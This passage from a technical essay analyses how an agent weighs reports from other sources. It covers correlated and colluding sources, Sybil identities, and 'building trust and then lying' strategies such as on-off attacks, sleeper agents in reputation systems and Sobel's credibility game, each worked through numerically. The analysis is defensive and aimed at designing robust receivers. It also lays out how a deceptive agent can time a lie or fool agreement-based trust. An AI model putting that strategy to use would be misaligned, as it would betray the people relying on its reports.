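This flexibility requires more data. A full matrix for nine locations has 72 free probabilities, while an exponent is a single number. If B always names the next location clockwise, an agent using the full matrix has to learn this separately for each of the nine columns. An agent whose model has one parameter for the shift and one for the noise can learn it from reports about any location, but will miss a bias that isn't a shift.

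A also needs to check reports in every state, including the rare ones. To estimate a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, it needs 25 checked reports from that state. If the state occurs in one round out of twenty, A must check about 500 rounds. Until then, A can infer little about B's accuracy in the rare state from its accuracy in the common one, and the rare state, such as a fire, may matter most. If A checks only the reports it acts on, like the taster who tried only the apples that B called sweet, it can't fill in the columns correctly.

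Even if A can't check individual reports, it can find B's offset if it knows the average true distance. If the distances average 20 metres and B's reports average 23, the offset is 3 metres. But A is then using its belief about the average as the standard, so an error in that belief has the same effect as the broken tape.

### A bias on some topics only

These remedies all assume that A knows what the bias depends on. Suppose B values houses, and A later sees their sale prices. In units of 10,000 pounds, B's errors have a variance of 1 and no bias, except that B overvalues houses in its own street by 3. One house in ten is in that street.

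If A learns a single offset for all of B's valuations, it will settle at the average error, 0.3. Subtracting this leaves the valuations of the few houses in B's street 2.7 too high and makes all the others 0.3 too low. A will also learn a single precision of 0.55, although the precision for B's street should be only 0.12 after this correction.

Estimating a separate offset for each street would solve the problem if A knew that streets mattered and had checked some sales in B's street. Ten random checks still have a 35 percent chance of missing that street. A could estimate what to expect there by learning how much B's offset varies between other streets. But if B has been unbiased in nine streets, this will make A more confident that B is unbiased in the tenth. To become suspicious in time, A would have to know that B owns a house there and is about to sell it, which A cannot learn from B's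 past errors.

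## Correlated and coordinated sources

A second valuer could have warned A about the houses in B's street, unless she had copied her figures from B. Two sources are less informative together when they make the same mistakes, and A cannot tell whether they do from their separate precisions.

### The joint precision of several sources

Adding precisions is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose $n$ unbiased sources report the same distance. Each one's error has variance $v$, so each has precision $\pi = 1/v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The sources are interchangeable, so A's best estimate is their plain average. The variance of that average is

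$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[\,n v + n(n-1)\rho v\,\big] = v\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

The first term in the bracket collects the sources' own variances and the second collects the covariances between them. Inverting the result gives the joint precision:

$$\Pi_n = \frac{n\,\pi}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten sources of precision 1 with $\rho = 0.5$ therefore have a joint precision of $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, rather than 10. As $n$ grows, the joint precision approaches $\pi/\rho$, so it can't exceed 2 however many such sources there are. We can split each error into a common part with variance $\rho v$ and a private part with variance $(1-\rho)v$. Averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the common part unchanged.

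| Number of sources, each of precision 1 | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds of this kind and called them "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reached a similar conclusion for experts who give probabilities.

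If A adds the ten precisions anyway, it believes that its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres when the real figure is 0.74. The average is still the right one, but A gives it too much weight against everything else it knows. For example, if A has also measured the distance itself, independently and with precision 2, it should give the ten reports 48 percent of the weight but gives them 83 percent.

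Correlation also changes which source A should ask next. Suppose A has heard from B, which has precision 1. It can now ask C, which also has precision 1 but whose errors correlate with B's at 0.9, or D, which has precision 0.5 but errs independently. A should ask D, because the combined precision is 1.5 for B and D but 1.05 for B and C. An agent that computes expected information gain from each source's own precision, ignoring the correlation, will ask C instead.

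A weaker source can add nothing once A has a stronger source's report. If C's precision is 0.25 and its errors correlate with B's at 0.5, the best weight for C's report is exactly zero when A already has B's. Without B's report, C's would count at its full precision of 0.25. A list of channel precisions, one per source, can't represent this, because the right weight for C's report depends on which other sources A has heard from.

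### Where dependence comes from

Graf (2026) warns in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* that independence routinely fails in collective settings. It can fail for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

Agents may share a prior. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the reuse of an existing map as one case where a fusion system doesn't know how its estimates correlate. If the map puts a wall in the wrong place, every robot that starts from it will tend to make the same error. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a less obvious version. Two agents track a vehicle without communicating, and at some moment their errors are independent, each with variance 1. The vehicle then makes a random movement, also with variance 1, that neither agent's model predicted. Until the next measurement, each agent's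 error has a variance of 2 and the two errors have a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 0.5.

Agents may also share a data source. Two robots that read the same camera will both miss what the camera misses, however carefully each one reasons.

A third possibility is that one source copies another. An exact copy has $\rho = 1$ and adds no information for a receiver who has heard the original. If B's report contributes odds of 4 to 1 and nine others repeat it, a receiver who multiplies the odds from all ten reports gets more than a million to 1. The copier need not be dishonest, and may be useful to a receiver who could not hear the original.

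Finally, sources may coordinate on purpose. They can then choose when their errors correlate, erring independently on Monday and agreeing on a false report on Tuesday. One agent can also pose as many, which computer security specialists call a Sybil attack. A receiver that gives each stranger a starting precision of only 0.1 still gives a hundred invented strangers a total of 10. The cap that limited an overconfident liar to 4 to 1, whatever confidence it claimed, fails in the same way, because five identities at 4 to 1 together contribute 1,024 to 1. A limit on each source only helps if A can tell how many sources there are.

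### Counting a shared prior again and again

Çatal and colleagues studied the shared prior in simulations of agents searching a network of locations for an object. With posterior sharing, the receiver adds the other agent's message, $p_2 + \ell_2$, to its own $p_1 + \ell_1$, so a prior they share is counted twice. The sum becomes each agent's prior for the next step, and the next exchange counts that prior twice as well. With no new evidence, two agents who both favour a location by 2 to 1 will favour it by 4 to 1 after one exchange, 16 to 1 after two and 256 to 1 after three.

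In the echo-chamber simulation, both agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. Çatal and colleagues restricted their movement so they couldn't gather more evidence. The agents still became more and more confident that it was at one of those two places. According to the paper, agents usually stay in this state unless all of them change their minds enough at the same time.

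In the self-doubt simulation, four agents kept believing that an object was in a location that each of them had visited and found empty. Their own observations had little influence because the beliefs they exchanged outweighed them. If four agents each start at odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the location and exchange beliefs once, each ends up at 6,561 to 1. Each failed look divides the odds by 4, so an agent would need seven in a row to start doubting the location, and the others' next messages arrive long before that.

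The remedy is likelihood sharing, in which each agent sends only its log likelihood, not its prior. This replaces belief sharing with ordinary belief updating. The sender reports where it is and whether it sees the object, as interpreted through the likelihood matrix that all the agents share, and the receiver updates as if it had looked there itself. When Çatal and colleagues reran both simulations with this rule, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

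They then compared the methods over every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five runs of each, and measured how often either of two agents found the object. Likelihood sharing did about as well as posterior sharing, and both did better than moving at random or not communicating. So likelihood sharing prevented the failures that the researchers had set up on purpose, but on average it didn't improve the search over posterior sharing. This may be because doubling log probabilities makes an agent overconfident without changing which location it ranks first. Agents that search the most likely place next could then look in much the same order under either method. A success rate is a poor measure of overconfidence, and the methods might have differed more if the agents had needed to decide when to stop searching.

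Likelihood sharing has its own drawbacks. An agent that joins late or misses a message never receives the evidence it missed, whereas a posterior would have included it. The rule also treats the other agents as independent observers, so it corrects for a shared prior but not for a shared camera. It doesn't stop a liar either. An agent that stands where the object is and reports "not visible" contributes 4 to 1 against the truth with each report, or 1,024 to 1 after five. Çatal and colleagues leave adversarial settings to later work.

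If the agents know exactly which belief they have in common, they can send posteriors and remove the extra copies of that belief afterwards. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier correction that divides the product of $n$ posteriors by $n-1$ copies of the common belief. Suppose two agents share a belief with odds of 9 to 1, and one of them then has a failed look, which lowers its odds to 2.25 to 1. Multiplying the two posteriors gives 20.25 to 1, and dividing once by 9 gives the correct odds of 2.25 to 1.

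Even with corrected beliefs, the robots in Wu and colleagues' experiments explored redundantly, because agents that believe the same things judge the same places worth visiting. The redundancy disappeared only when each robot's plan accounted for the evidence its teammates were about to collect.

### Fusion when nobody knows the correlation

In a large network, an agent usually can't tell what information two estimates share. Forsling and colleagues give the example of road vehicles that exchange estimates with each other, ground stations and cloud services until nobody can tell which sensor a piece of information came from. Shared information also becomes harder to remove over time, because each agent blends it with its own allowance for how the world may have changed.

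Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule for this situation in 1997, called covariance intersection. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be the precisions of two estimates $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$. For a single quantity these are ordinary numbers, and for a position with several coordinates they are matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. The fused estimate $\hat{x}$ and its precision $\Pi$ are

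$$\Pi = \omega\,\Pi_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Pi_2, \qquad \Pi\,\hat{x} = \omega\,\Pi_1\hat{x}_1 + (1-\omega)\,\Pi_2\hat{x}_2,$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses the $\omega$ that leaves the least uncertainty, for instance the smallest total variance. Ordinary fusion is the same formula without the two weights.

The rule never claims more precision than the fused estimate really has, provided the two inputs don't overstate theirs. For a single quantity, the proof is short. Let the two errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, so that $\Pi_1 = 1/s_1^2$ and $\Pi_2 = 1/s_2^2$. The worst case is a correlation of 1, in which the errors add up fully and the fused estimate has a standard deviation of

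$$\frac{1}{\Pi}\left(\frac{\omega}{s_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{s_2}\right).$$

The bracket is a weighted average, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, which here is $\Pi$. The real variance is therefore at most $\Pi/\Pi^2 = 1/\Pi$, the variance the rule gives.

Covariance intersection avoids counting shared evidence twice, but it loses some of the private evidence. Suppose two estimates each combine private evidence of precision 1 with the same common evidence of precision 1. The total evidence has precision 3. Adding the two estimates' precisions gives 4, because the common evidence is counted twice. Covariance intersection counts the common evidence once but weights the two private parts by $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, which gives a precision of 2, the same as either estimate alone.

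For a single quantity, the rule can't improve on the more precise estimate, because a weighted average of two precisions can't exceed the larger one. It is then best to keep that estimate and discard the other. The rule helps when each estimate is more precise along a different dimension. Suppose B locates an object with precision 4 from east to west and 0.25 from north to south, and C has the same precisions the other way round. Either source alone leaves a total variance of 4.25. Covariance intersection with $\omega = 0.5$ reduces this to 0.94, compared with 0.47 if A knew that the errors were independent.

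Forsling and colleagues show the benefit in a simulation where a car and a truck track a van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. When the car and truck fused the estimates as if they were independent, they double-counted shared information until the combined estimate was too confident to respond to new measurements and overshot the van's turn. The estimate did not overshoot when they used covariance intersection. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no rule gives a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though this need not hold for three or more.

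A dishonest source can violate the condition about the inputs. If B honestly claims a precision of 1 for a distance and a liar claims 1,000, the rule keeps the liar's estimate and discards B's. A therefore has to use the precision it has learned for each source, not the precision the source claims.

For probabilities over categories, the counterpart is geometric-mean pooling, or the logarithmic opinion pool. This is the weighted rule from *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, with weights that sum to 1. For normal distributions with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, it is identical to covariance intersection. Several recent proposals for groups of artificial agents use it. In *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025) have active-inference agents in a network fuse their beliefs by repeatedly taking geometric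 means and rescaling. *LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the pool for combining priors that language models generate from different local contexts, partly because a group gets the same answer whether it pools its beliefs before or after it sees new data.

The joint-precision formula shows what the plain geometric mean assumes. For $n$ equally good sources with normal errors, the correct exponent on each source's likelihood is

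$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With independent sources, the exponent is 1 and A multiplies the likelihoods as usual. With identical errors, the exponent is $1/n$, which gives the geometric mean. If ten agents each report 0.8, the geometric mean is also 0.8, which is right for ten copies of one opinion but far too low for ten independent ones.

A source with even a small weight can rule out an option by giving it a probability of zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the veto effect. Choosing the weights by confidence doesn't help. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of agents searching a grid, gives more weight to senders with more concentrated beliefs. But agents in an echo chamber also have concentrated beliefs, so this weighting can give the most weight to the agents that have double-counted the most.

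### Three colluders among five sources

Pooling reports cautiously keeps A from becoming too certain, but it doesn't determine which sources A should believe. If A has learned its weights from agreement, coordinated sources can control those weights.

Suppose five sources report a distance to agent A every day, and A never learns the true one. B and C are honest, with independent errors of variance 1. D, E and F privately agree on a single number each day, and its error has variance 9. A compares each source with the average of the other four, takes the mean squared difference as that source's error variance, and inverts it to get a precision. A then repeats the calculation, weighting the other sources by the precisions from the first pass. The table gives the results for a long record.

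| | Precision of B and C, each | Precision of D, E and F, each | Colluders' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one pass | 0.16 | 0.42 | 79% |
| After two passes | 0.12 | 1.35 | 94% |
| After three passes | 0.11 | 14.9 | 99.5% |
| True values | 1.00 | 0.11 | about 5% |

The true share in the last row counts the three colluders as one source. Each pass makes A's error worse. The colluders look precise because their reports match, so A gives them more weight in the average. The honest sources then look imprecise because they differ from that average. With more passes, A's estimate of the colluders' precision grows without limit, and A ends up assigning each honest source about the precision it should assign the colluders.

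If only D and E had colluded and F had been honest with an error variance of 1, the same procedure would have converged on the honest sources. Agreement-based learning can therefore work when most sources are honest and independent. But an honest majority offers little protection if new identities are easy to create, because an outvoted colluder can add two more.

A might become suspicious because D, E and F agree to the last decimal place, which independent instruments almost never do. The colluders can easily hide this by each adding private noise with a variance of 0.5 to the agreed number. Any two of their reports will then differ with a variance of 1, as those of two good, independent instruments would. A can't tell from the disagreements alone whether D, E and F are three excellent sources or effectively one bad source.

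### Telling collusion from competence

A can't solve the problem by treating agreement as suspicious, since honest experts agree partly because they are right. If the true distance varies from day to day with a variance of 9, reports from two sources with independent errors of variance 1 will correlate at 0.9. The joint-precision formula uses the correlation between their errors, which is zero here.

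Sources also agree because they use the same evidence in similar ways. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who never confer. Each expert forms a weighted average of the same cues, such as medical test results, with some random error. Their opinions correlate more when the cues correlate with each other, when there are more cues, when the experts weight them alike and when the random errors are smaller. If two experts weight all cues equally, the correlation between them is $1/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the variance of an expert's random error divided by the variance of the error-free average. If $\delta$ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.8.

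Real experts can agree this closely. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. That follows if the experts share errors, but correlated forecasts alone don't show that they do, because some of the correlation may come from the truth they are all tracking.

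A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose sources B and C each name one of nine locations and are each right 80 percent of the time, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other eight. If they are independent, they both give the right answer in 64 percent of rounds and the same wrong answer in only 0.5 percent. If C copies B, they are both right in 80 percent of rounds and give the same wrong answer in 20 percent. One shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.25, and one shared mistake multiplies them by 40. A receiver that initially assigns copying a probability of 1 percent will raise it to 29 percent after one shared mistake and 94 percent after two.

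This test works only if A sometimes learns the truth. It detects dependence but doesn't identify the cause, since B and C may both have fallen for the same decoy. The shared mistake also has to be distinctive, because if there are only two boxes, everyone who is wrong names the same one.

Timing can help separate the causes. A copier can't report before the original, so if C's answers always follow B's, and C corrects itself only after B does, copying becomes more likely. However, a slower honest observer would also report second. A stronger test is for A to intervene, either by asking C before B has spoken or by questioning the two separately about details they had no reason to agree on in advance. If C's accuracy drops when it can't hear B, A can infer that C was relying on B.

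The most direct evidence is provenance, a record of which observations each report depends on. If every observation keeps the same identifier as agents pass it on, A can count each one once and see when two reports both rest on camera 7. But the record is itself a claim by the source. A digital signature can prove that the holder of a particular key sent a message, but not that ten keys belong to ten different agents, or that any of them observed anything. To limit false identities, a designer needs something outside the belief update, such as an authority that vouches for identities or a requirement that makes new ones harder to create.

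A good record of past independence may not protect A against deliberate coordination. Physical causes of correlation, such as a shared camera, tend to leave traces in every batch of reports, but colluders can report honestly and independently whenever A is likely to check. They can then earn high precisions for all their identities and coordinate only on the one report that matters to them.

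## Building trust and then lying

A single source, like colluders, can be honest in every report but one. It tells the truth until A has learned a high precision for it, then sends a false report when A has a lot to lose. German counter-intelligence did this in the Second World War with captured Soviet radio operators, keeping their messages largely accurate at first so that Moscow would go on believing them.

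The strategy is well known to engineers who design reputation systems, which score users of a market or network by their past conduct. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a "camouflage attack", in which dishonest advisers give fair ratings early on and unfair ones later. It warns that trust models designed for attackers who behave consistently may be vulnerable. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes an "on-off attack", in which an attacker alternates between periods of good and bad behaviour. A seller can also be honest in many cheap sales and cheat in a few expensive ones, which *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) calls a value-imbalance attack. This works because the score doesn't account for the value of each sale.

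### How many lies it takes

Suppose A keeps two counts for B, "right" and "wrong", and starts each at 1. After 50 true reports the counts are 51 and 1, and A estimates B's accuracy at 0.98. Each lie that A later discovers offsets one true report, so B can tell 50 such lies before the estimate falls to one half.

If A's memory holds at most 32 counts, like that of the simulated lookouts, B's old reports fade. After 50 true reports, 19 exposed lies bring A's estimate down to one half. If the memory is completely full of true reports, it takes 23 lies, and further true reports don't raise that number.

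Trust can fall faster when reports are about distances, because the size of the error matters. Suppose A starts with a Gamma distribution over B's precision, with shape 2 and rate 2, and B sends 50 honest reports with a mean squared error of 0.032. The mean precision rises to 9.6, and one lie that is off by 5 metres lowers it to 1.8. But if A's own belief has a precision of 1, A moves 91 percent of the way to the false distance before trust falls. If B lies again in the same situation, A will still move 64 percent of the way.

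### Detecting a switch

A can do better with a model that expects sources to turn dishonest suddenly. Suppose an honest B has a 1 percent chance of switching before each report and stays dishonest once it has switched. An honest B is wrong 5 percent of the time and a dishonest one 90 percent. Let $o$ be the odds, after the latest report, that B has switched. If the next report turns out to be false, the new odds are

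$$o' = \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{o + 0.01}{0.99}.$$

The first fraction is the weight of the evidence, 18 to 1, and the second allows for a switch since the latest report. If A was sure that B was honest until now, one exposed lie raises the probability of a switch to 0.15, two raise it to 0.78 and three to 0.98. A's estimate of the probability that the next report will be true falls from 0.94 to 0.81 after one lie and to 0.29 after two. The detector therefore needs two lies, compared with 50 for the plain counts.

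The detector does not protect A from the first lie, which may do all the damage. Just before that lie, A expects B to be right 94 percent of the time and gives the report odds of about 16 to 1. The detector reacts only when A discovers the lie, and by then A may have acted on it.

No other way of learning from the record can fix this. Until B first lies, its record is the same as that of an honest source that has made no mistakes, so any rule that computes trust from the record alone must give both the same weight. The hierarchical Gaussian filter has the same problem because it learns about change from prediction errors, and B has not caused any.

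The 1 percent switching rate can also be right on average but badly wrong for a particular report. Suppose one source in a hundred is waiting to lie until A has a great deal at stake. A might correctly learn how rarely sources switch, but it would be wrong to assign the same risk to every report, because the lies will come when the stakes are highest.

### What faster forgetting costs

Designers often respond to on-off attacks by making the system discount old evidence faster. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving recent or important evidence more weight, so that an attack sharply lowers the attacker's score. The table shows what happens when A lowers the cap on its two counts.

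| Cap on the counts | Exposed lies that bring a perfect record down to 0.5 | True reports that raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 | Standard deviation of the estimate for an honest source that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23 | 53 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.18 |

The faster reaction hurts honest sources because A's estimate of them becomes noisier. With a cap of 2, any two mistakes in a row push the estimate below one half. If a source is right 80 percent of the time, its last two reports will both be wrong 4 percent of the time.

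A short memory also makes trust easier to earn. Suppose B repeatedly tells four truths and then a lie. With a cap of 4, A's estimate is back at 0.88 before each lie, although B is right only 80 percent of the time. With a cap of 32, the estimate before each lie is 0.81, which is much closer to B's true rate. So a short memory limits the harm from a source that changes permanently, but it helps one that lies at intervals.

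The switch detector penalizes honest sources less, provided that they rarely err. A source that is wrong 5 percent of the time makes two mistakes in a row about once in 420 reports, and a single true report then lowers the probability of a switch from 0.78 to 0.27. But if honest sources are wrong 20 percent of the time, the detector needs three false reports in a row to put the probability of a switch above 0.5, and an honest source still sets it off roughly once in 150 reports.

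A source that needs only one successful lie can benefit from building trust first, even if it loses its reputation afterwards. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated "sleeper agents" that behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. Their reputations eventually fell to about the level of entities that had behaved badly from the start, so the paper concludes that the strategy offers no long-term advantage. But this compares only the final scores and leaves out the harm done while the scores were falling.

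### A partner that turns hostile

Shah and Pashea simulated an abrupt betrayal with an active-inference agent. In each round, the agent chooses one of four partners and invests between 0 and 5 of its 10 points. If the partner cooperates, the investment triples and the two split it equally, for a net gain of half the agent's investment. If the partner defects, the agent loses the whole investment. In a single round, investing gains points on average only if the partner cooperates more than two-thirds of the time.

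Each partner has a type and a stance towards the agent, both hidden, which set how likely it is to cooperate.

| Stance | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hostile | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

High investments tend to make a partner more trusting, and low ones tend to make it hostile. The agent infers each partner's type and stance from its responses and the payoffs. It also keeps a separate confidence in its model of each partner. If the model gave the partner's actual response a probability of $p$, the evidence for that confidence is

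$$\phi = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{0.5},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. A response it expected with probability 0.9 contributes $0.59\alpha$, and one it expected with probability 0.1 contributes $-1.61\alpha$. The agent's confidence in a partner model sets its policy precision for plans involving that partner, so a confident agent commits more firmly to the plans that score best.

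This rule raises confidence in predictable partners, so a partner that reliably defects can earn as much confidence as one that reliably cooperates. In the simulations, precision had a partial correlation of −0.66 with surprise but only 0.09 with payoff, with a confidence interval for the latter that included zero. When all partners shared a single confidence estimate, the correlation with surprise weakened to −0.45.

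Shah and Pashea tested the effect of the confidence estimate by running a version in which the agent kept updating the estimate but never used it. They compared the two versions by the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the available plans. With 5,184 combinations of partner and plan, the maximum entropy is about 8.55 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms). Using the confidence estimate lowered entropy by 0.770 nats (95 percent confidence interval 0.577 to 0.966), which is like cutting the number of plans under serious consideration by about half.

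The agent earned 2,003.3 points over 200 rounds when it used its confidence and 1,966.8 when it tracked its confidence without using it. The interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 84.1, so the advantage could be due to chance. An agent that never invested would have earned exactly 2,000. Confidence also hardly changed the agent's choice of partner. The agent picked the cooperator in 29.6 percent of rounds, compared with 30.7 percent in a control with no confidence estimate.

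In the betrayal experiment, one partner began as an exploiter with a trusting stance and turned hostile at round 31 of 120. Its probability of cooperating then fell from 0.70 to 0.10. The table compares the full agent with the control that had no confidence estimate, averaged over 30 runs.

| Measure over the whole episode | Difference from the control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the agent's choices (nats) | −2.149 | −2.379 to −1.895 |
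| Accuracy in inferring both type and stance | +0.158 | 0.084 to 0.226 |
| Cumulative payoff (points) | +58.2 | 37.5 to 82.3 |

Confidence built up before the switch continued to affect the agent's choices afterwards. Shah and Pashea call this a limitation, because the agent has no way to infer that its confidence is out of date. The agent still earned about half a point more per round than the control, but the totals include the 30 rounds before the switch, so they don't show whether stale confidence helped or hurt after it. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that confidence improves inference, because confidence affects which partners the agent deals with and therefore what it observes, but not how it updates its beliefs.

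The betrayal also made the partner easier to predict, because an exploiter cooperates 70 percent of the time when trusting but defects 90 percent of the time when hostile. Once the agent has recognised the new stance, it should therefore be more confident in its model than before and firmly avoid investing. A channel precision, by contrast, should fall when a source's reports stop being informative.

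In related runs, the partner changed from a trusting cooperator to a hostile exploiter at round 81 of 200. Agents that started out confident and revised their confidence quickly earned the most (2,285.8 points), while those that started out cautious and revised slowly earned the least (2,166.0). But a higher $\alpha$, meaning a stronger reaction, did not always earn more. When the partner became a trusting cooperator again at round 121, the confident and reactive agents that returned to it did so after an average of 3.5 rounds, compared with 14.5 for cautious and reactive ones. Such quick forgiveness would benefit a partner that had really reformed, but also one running an on-off attack.

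The experiment covers only part of the problem of a lying source. The scripted partners sent no reports, so the agent never had to decide whether to believe one. The switch also came at a fixed round regardless of the agent's confidence, whereas a deliberate betrayer would have waited until the agent was ready to invest heavily.

### When an enemy behaves like a friend

Game theory can explain the timing of the lie because it treats the source's honesty as a choice. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender is either a friend, whose preferences match the receiver's, or an enemy, whose preferences are opposed (as summarized in *Honestly Dishonest*). The two interact a limited number of times. A sender can show that it is reliable only through its conduct, so even an enemy may want to build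 a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when an enemy benefits from exploiting that reputation.

A simplified version with two reports shows how the enemy decides. B knows which of two equally likely boxes holds an object. A hears B's report and then states a probability for each box. A loses the stake multiplied by the square of the probability it gave to the wrong box, so it does best by stating what it believes. A assigns probability 0.8 to B being a friend, who always tells the truth, and 0.2 to B being an enemy, who gains whatever A loses. The first report has a stake of 1 and the second a stake of $X$, and A learns the truth after each.

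Suppose A expects even an enemy to be honest the first time, and so fully believes the first report. An enemy that lies at once gains 1. A then ignores it, gives each box a probability of one half in the second round and loses $0.25X$. An enemy that waits gains nothing from the first report. It then lies in the second round, when A gives its report a probability of 0.8, and gains $0.64X$. Waiting is better if

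$$0.64X > 1 + 0.25X, \qquad \text{or } X > 2.6.$$

If $X$ is below 0.8, the enemy does best to lie immediately. Between 0.8 and 2.6, it sometimes lies immediately and sometimes waits, so that A can't be sure what a true first report means. The enemy behaves like a friend as long as the later opportunity to lie is valuable enough, and lies when no better opportunity remains.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that agents in models of this kind usually build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust. The end of a relationship is especially dangerous because B will no longer need its reputation. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* describes sellers who use up their entire reputation by cheating and then leave the market.

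### Strategic receivers and precision learners

A receiver that understands this game interprets B's good record differently from one that only learns a precision. When $X$ is above 2.6, friends and enemies both tell the truth in the first round, so a true report is no evidence that B is a friend. A's trust for the second report should therefore stay at 0.8.

More true reports don't help A if the final stake is large enough. Suppose B sends 50 reports with a stake of 1 before the decisive one. An enemy that lies at the start loses its influence over all the later reports, but it also stops helping A, which is worth 0.25 per report to the enemy. It still prefers to wait until the last report to lie if the stake on that report is above 34. The strategic receiver will then give the last report a 0.8 probability of being true, while a receiver that counts true reports will give it 0.98.

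If B is a friend with probability 0.8, the expected loss on the last report, per unit of stake, is 0.16 for the strategic receiver, 0.19 for the counting receiver and 0.25 for a receiver that ignores B, so the counting receiver still gains from listening. If the probability is only 0.6, and the last stake is large enough for an enemy to wait for it before lying, the expected loss is 0.24 for the strategic receiver and 0.38 for the counting receiver, which would do better on that report by ignoring B.

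B may be more likely to lie when it knows the stakes are high, so the stakes matter to A's beliefs as well as its actions. A's model of B should give the same words a lower precision when B would profit more from lying. A single precision learned from everyday reports can't represent this dependence on stakes.

The strategic receiver also has disadvantages. It needs a belief about how common enemies are and what they want, which it may not be able to learn from the record. Its suspicion can also change what honest sources report. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decision maker who suspects that an adviser may be biased towards one option. In any equilibrium where the advice is informative, recommending that option lowers the adviser's reputation, even if the recommendation turns out to be right. An honest adviser who wants to be heard in future may therefore avoid recommending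 it even when she believes it is best. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information. A receiver that just counts correct reports doesn't lower her reputation for a correct recommendation.

A false report does less damage to an enemy's credibility when friends also make mistakes. In the simplified game, friends never err, so one false report proves that B is an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is imperfect. It finds that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because the public can't be sure that a wrong announcement was a lie. Suppose an enemy lies 90 percent of the time in a given situation. If friends are wrong 5 percent of the time, one false report lowers the probability that B is a friend from 0.8 to 0.18.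 If friends are wrong 20 percent of the time, it falls only to 0.47, and B may still have enough credibility to try again.

### The price of trust and the cost of one lie

For a designer, then, the level of trust that B has reached is less important than what B paid for it and what B can do with it. Let $c$ be the cost to an enemy of each true report, including the help it gives A. Let $n$ be the number of true reports A requires before relying on B for something important. Let $L$ be the largest stake on a single report, and $w$ the share of that stake that a believed lie costs A beyond what A would have lost without B. Leaving aside the small gain from lying at once, building up trust in order to betray it pays when

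$$wL > nc.$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.25 and $w$ is 0.64 − 0.25, or 0.39. If the decisive report has a stake of 1,000, A would have to require about 1,560 true reports with a stake of 1 to make waiting unprofitable for an enemy. A's precision for B enters the inequality only through $w$, which rises as A becomes more willing to believe B. The inequality doesn't include how fast A forgets, because forgetting affects only what happens after the lie.

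A long trial period is a weak defence if an enemy can make true reports at almost no loss to itself. B can build a perfect record by reporting facts that A could easily have found elsewhere, which gives A no real help. Exposure also harms B less if B can return under a new name. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* calls this whitewashing, and in the models it tests, a new account starts with a default trustworthiness of 0.5.

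A can shorten the trial if it controls the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a repeated communication game in which the stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. The boxes example shows why this can work. Suppose A never risks more than 1 point plus what it has already gained from B's true reports. If A fully believes B, it loses an extra 0.75 of the stake when B lies and gains 0.25 when B tells the truth. The amount A can safely risk therefore grows by a third with each true report, and the stake can reach 1,000 after about 23 of them. Whenever B first lies, A ends up at most 1 point worse off than if it had never met B.

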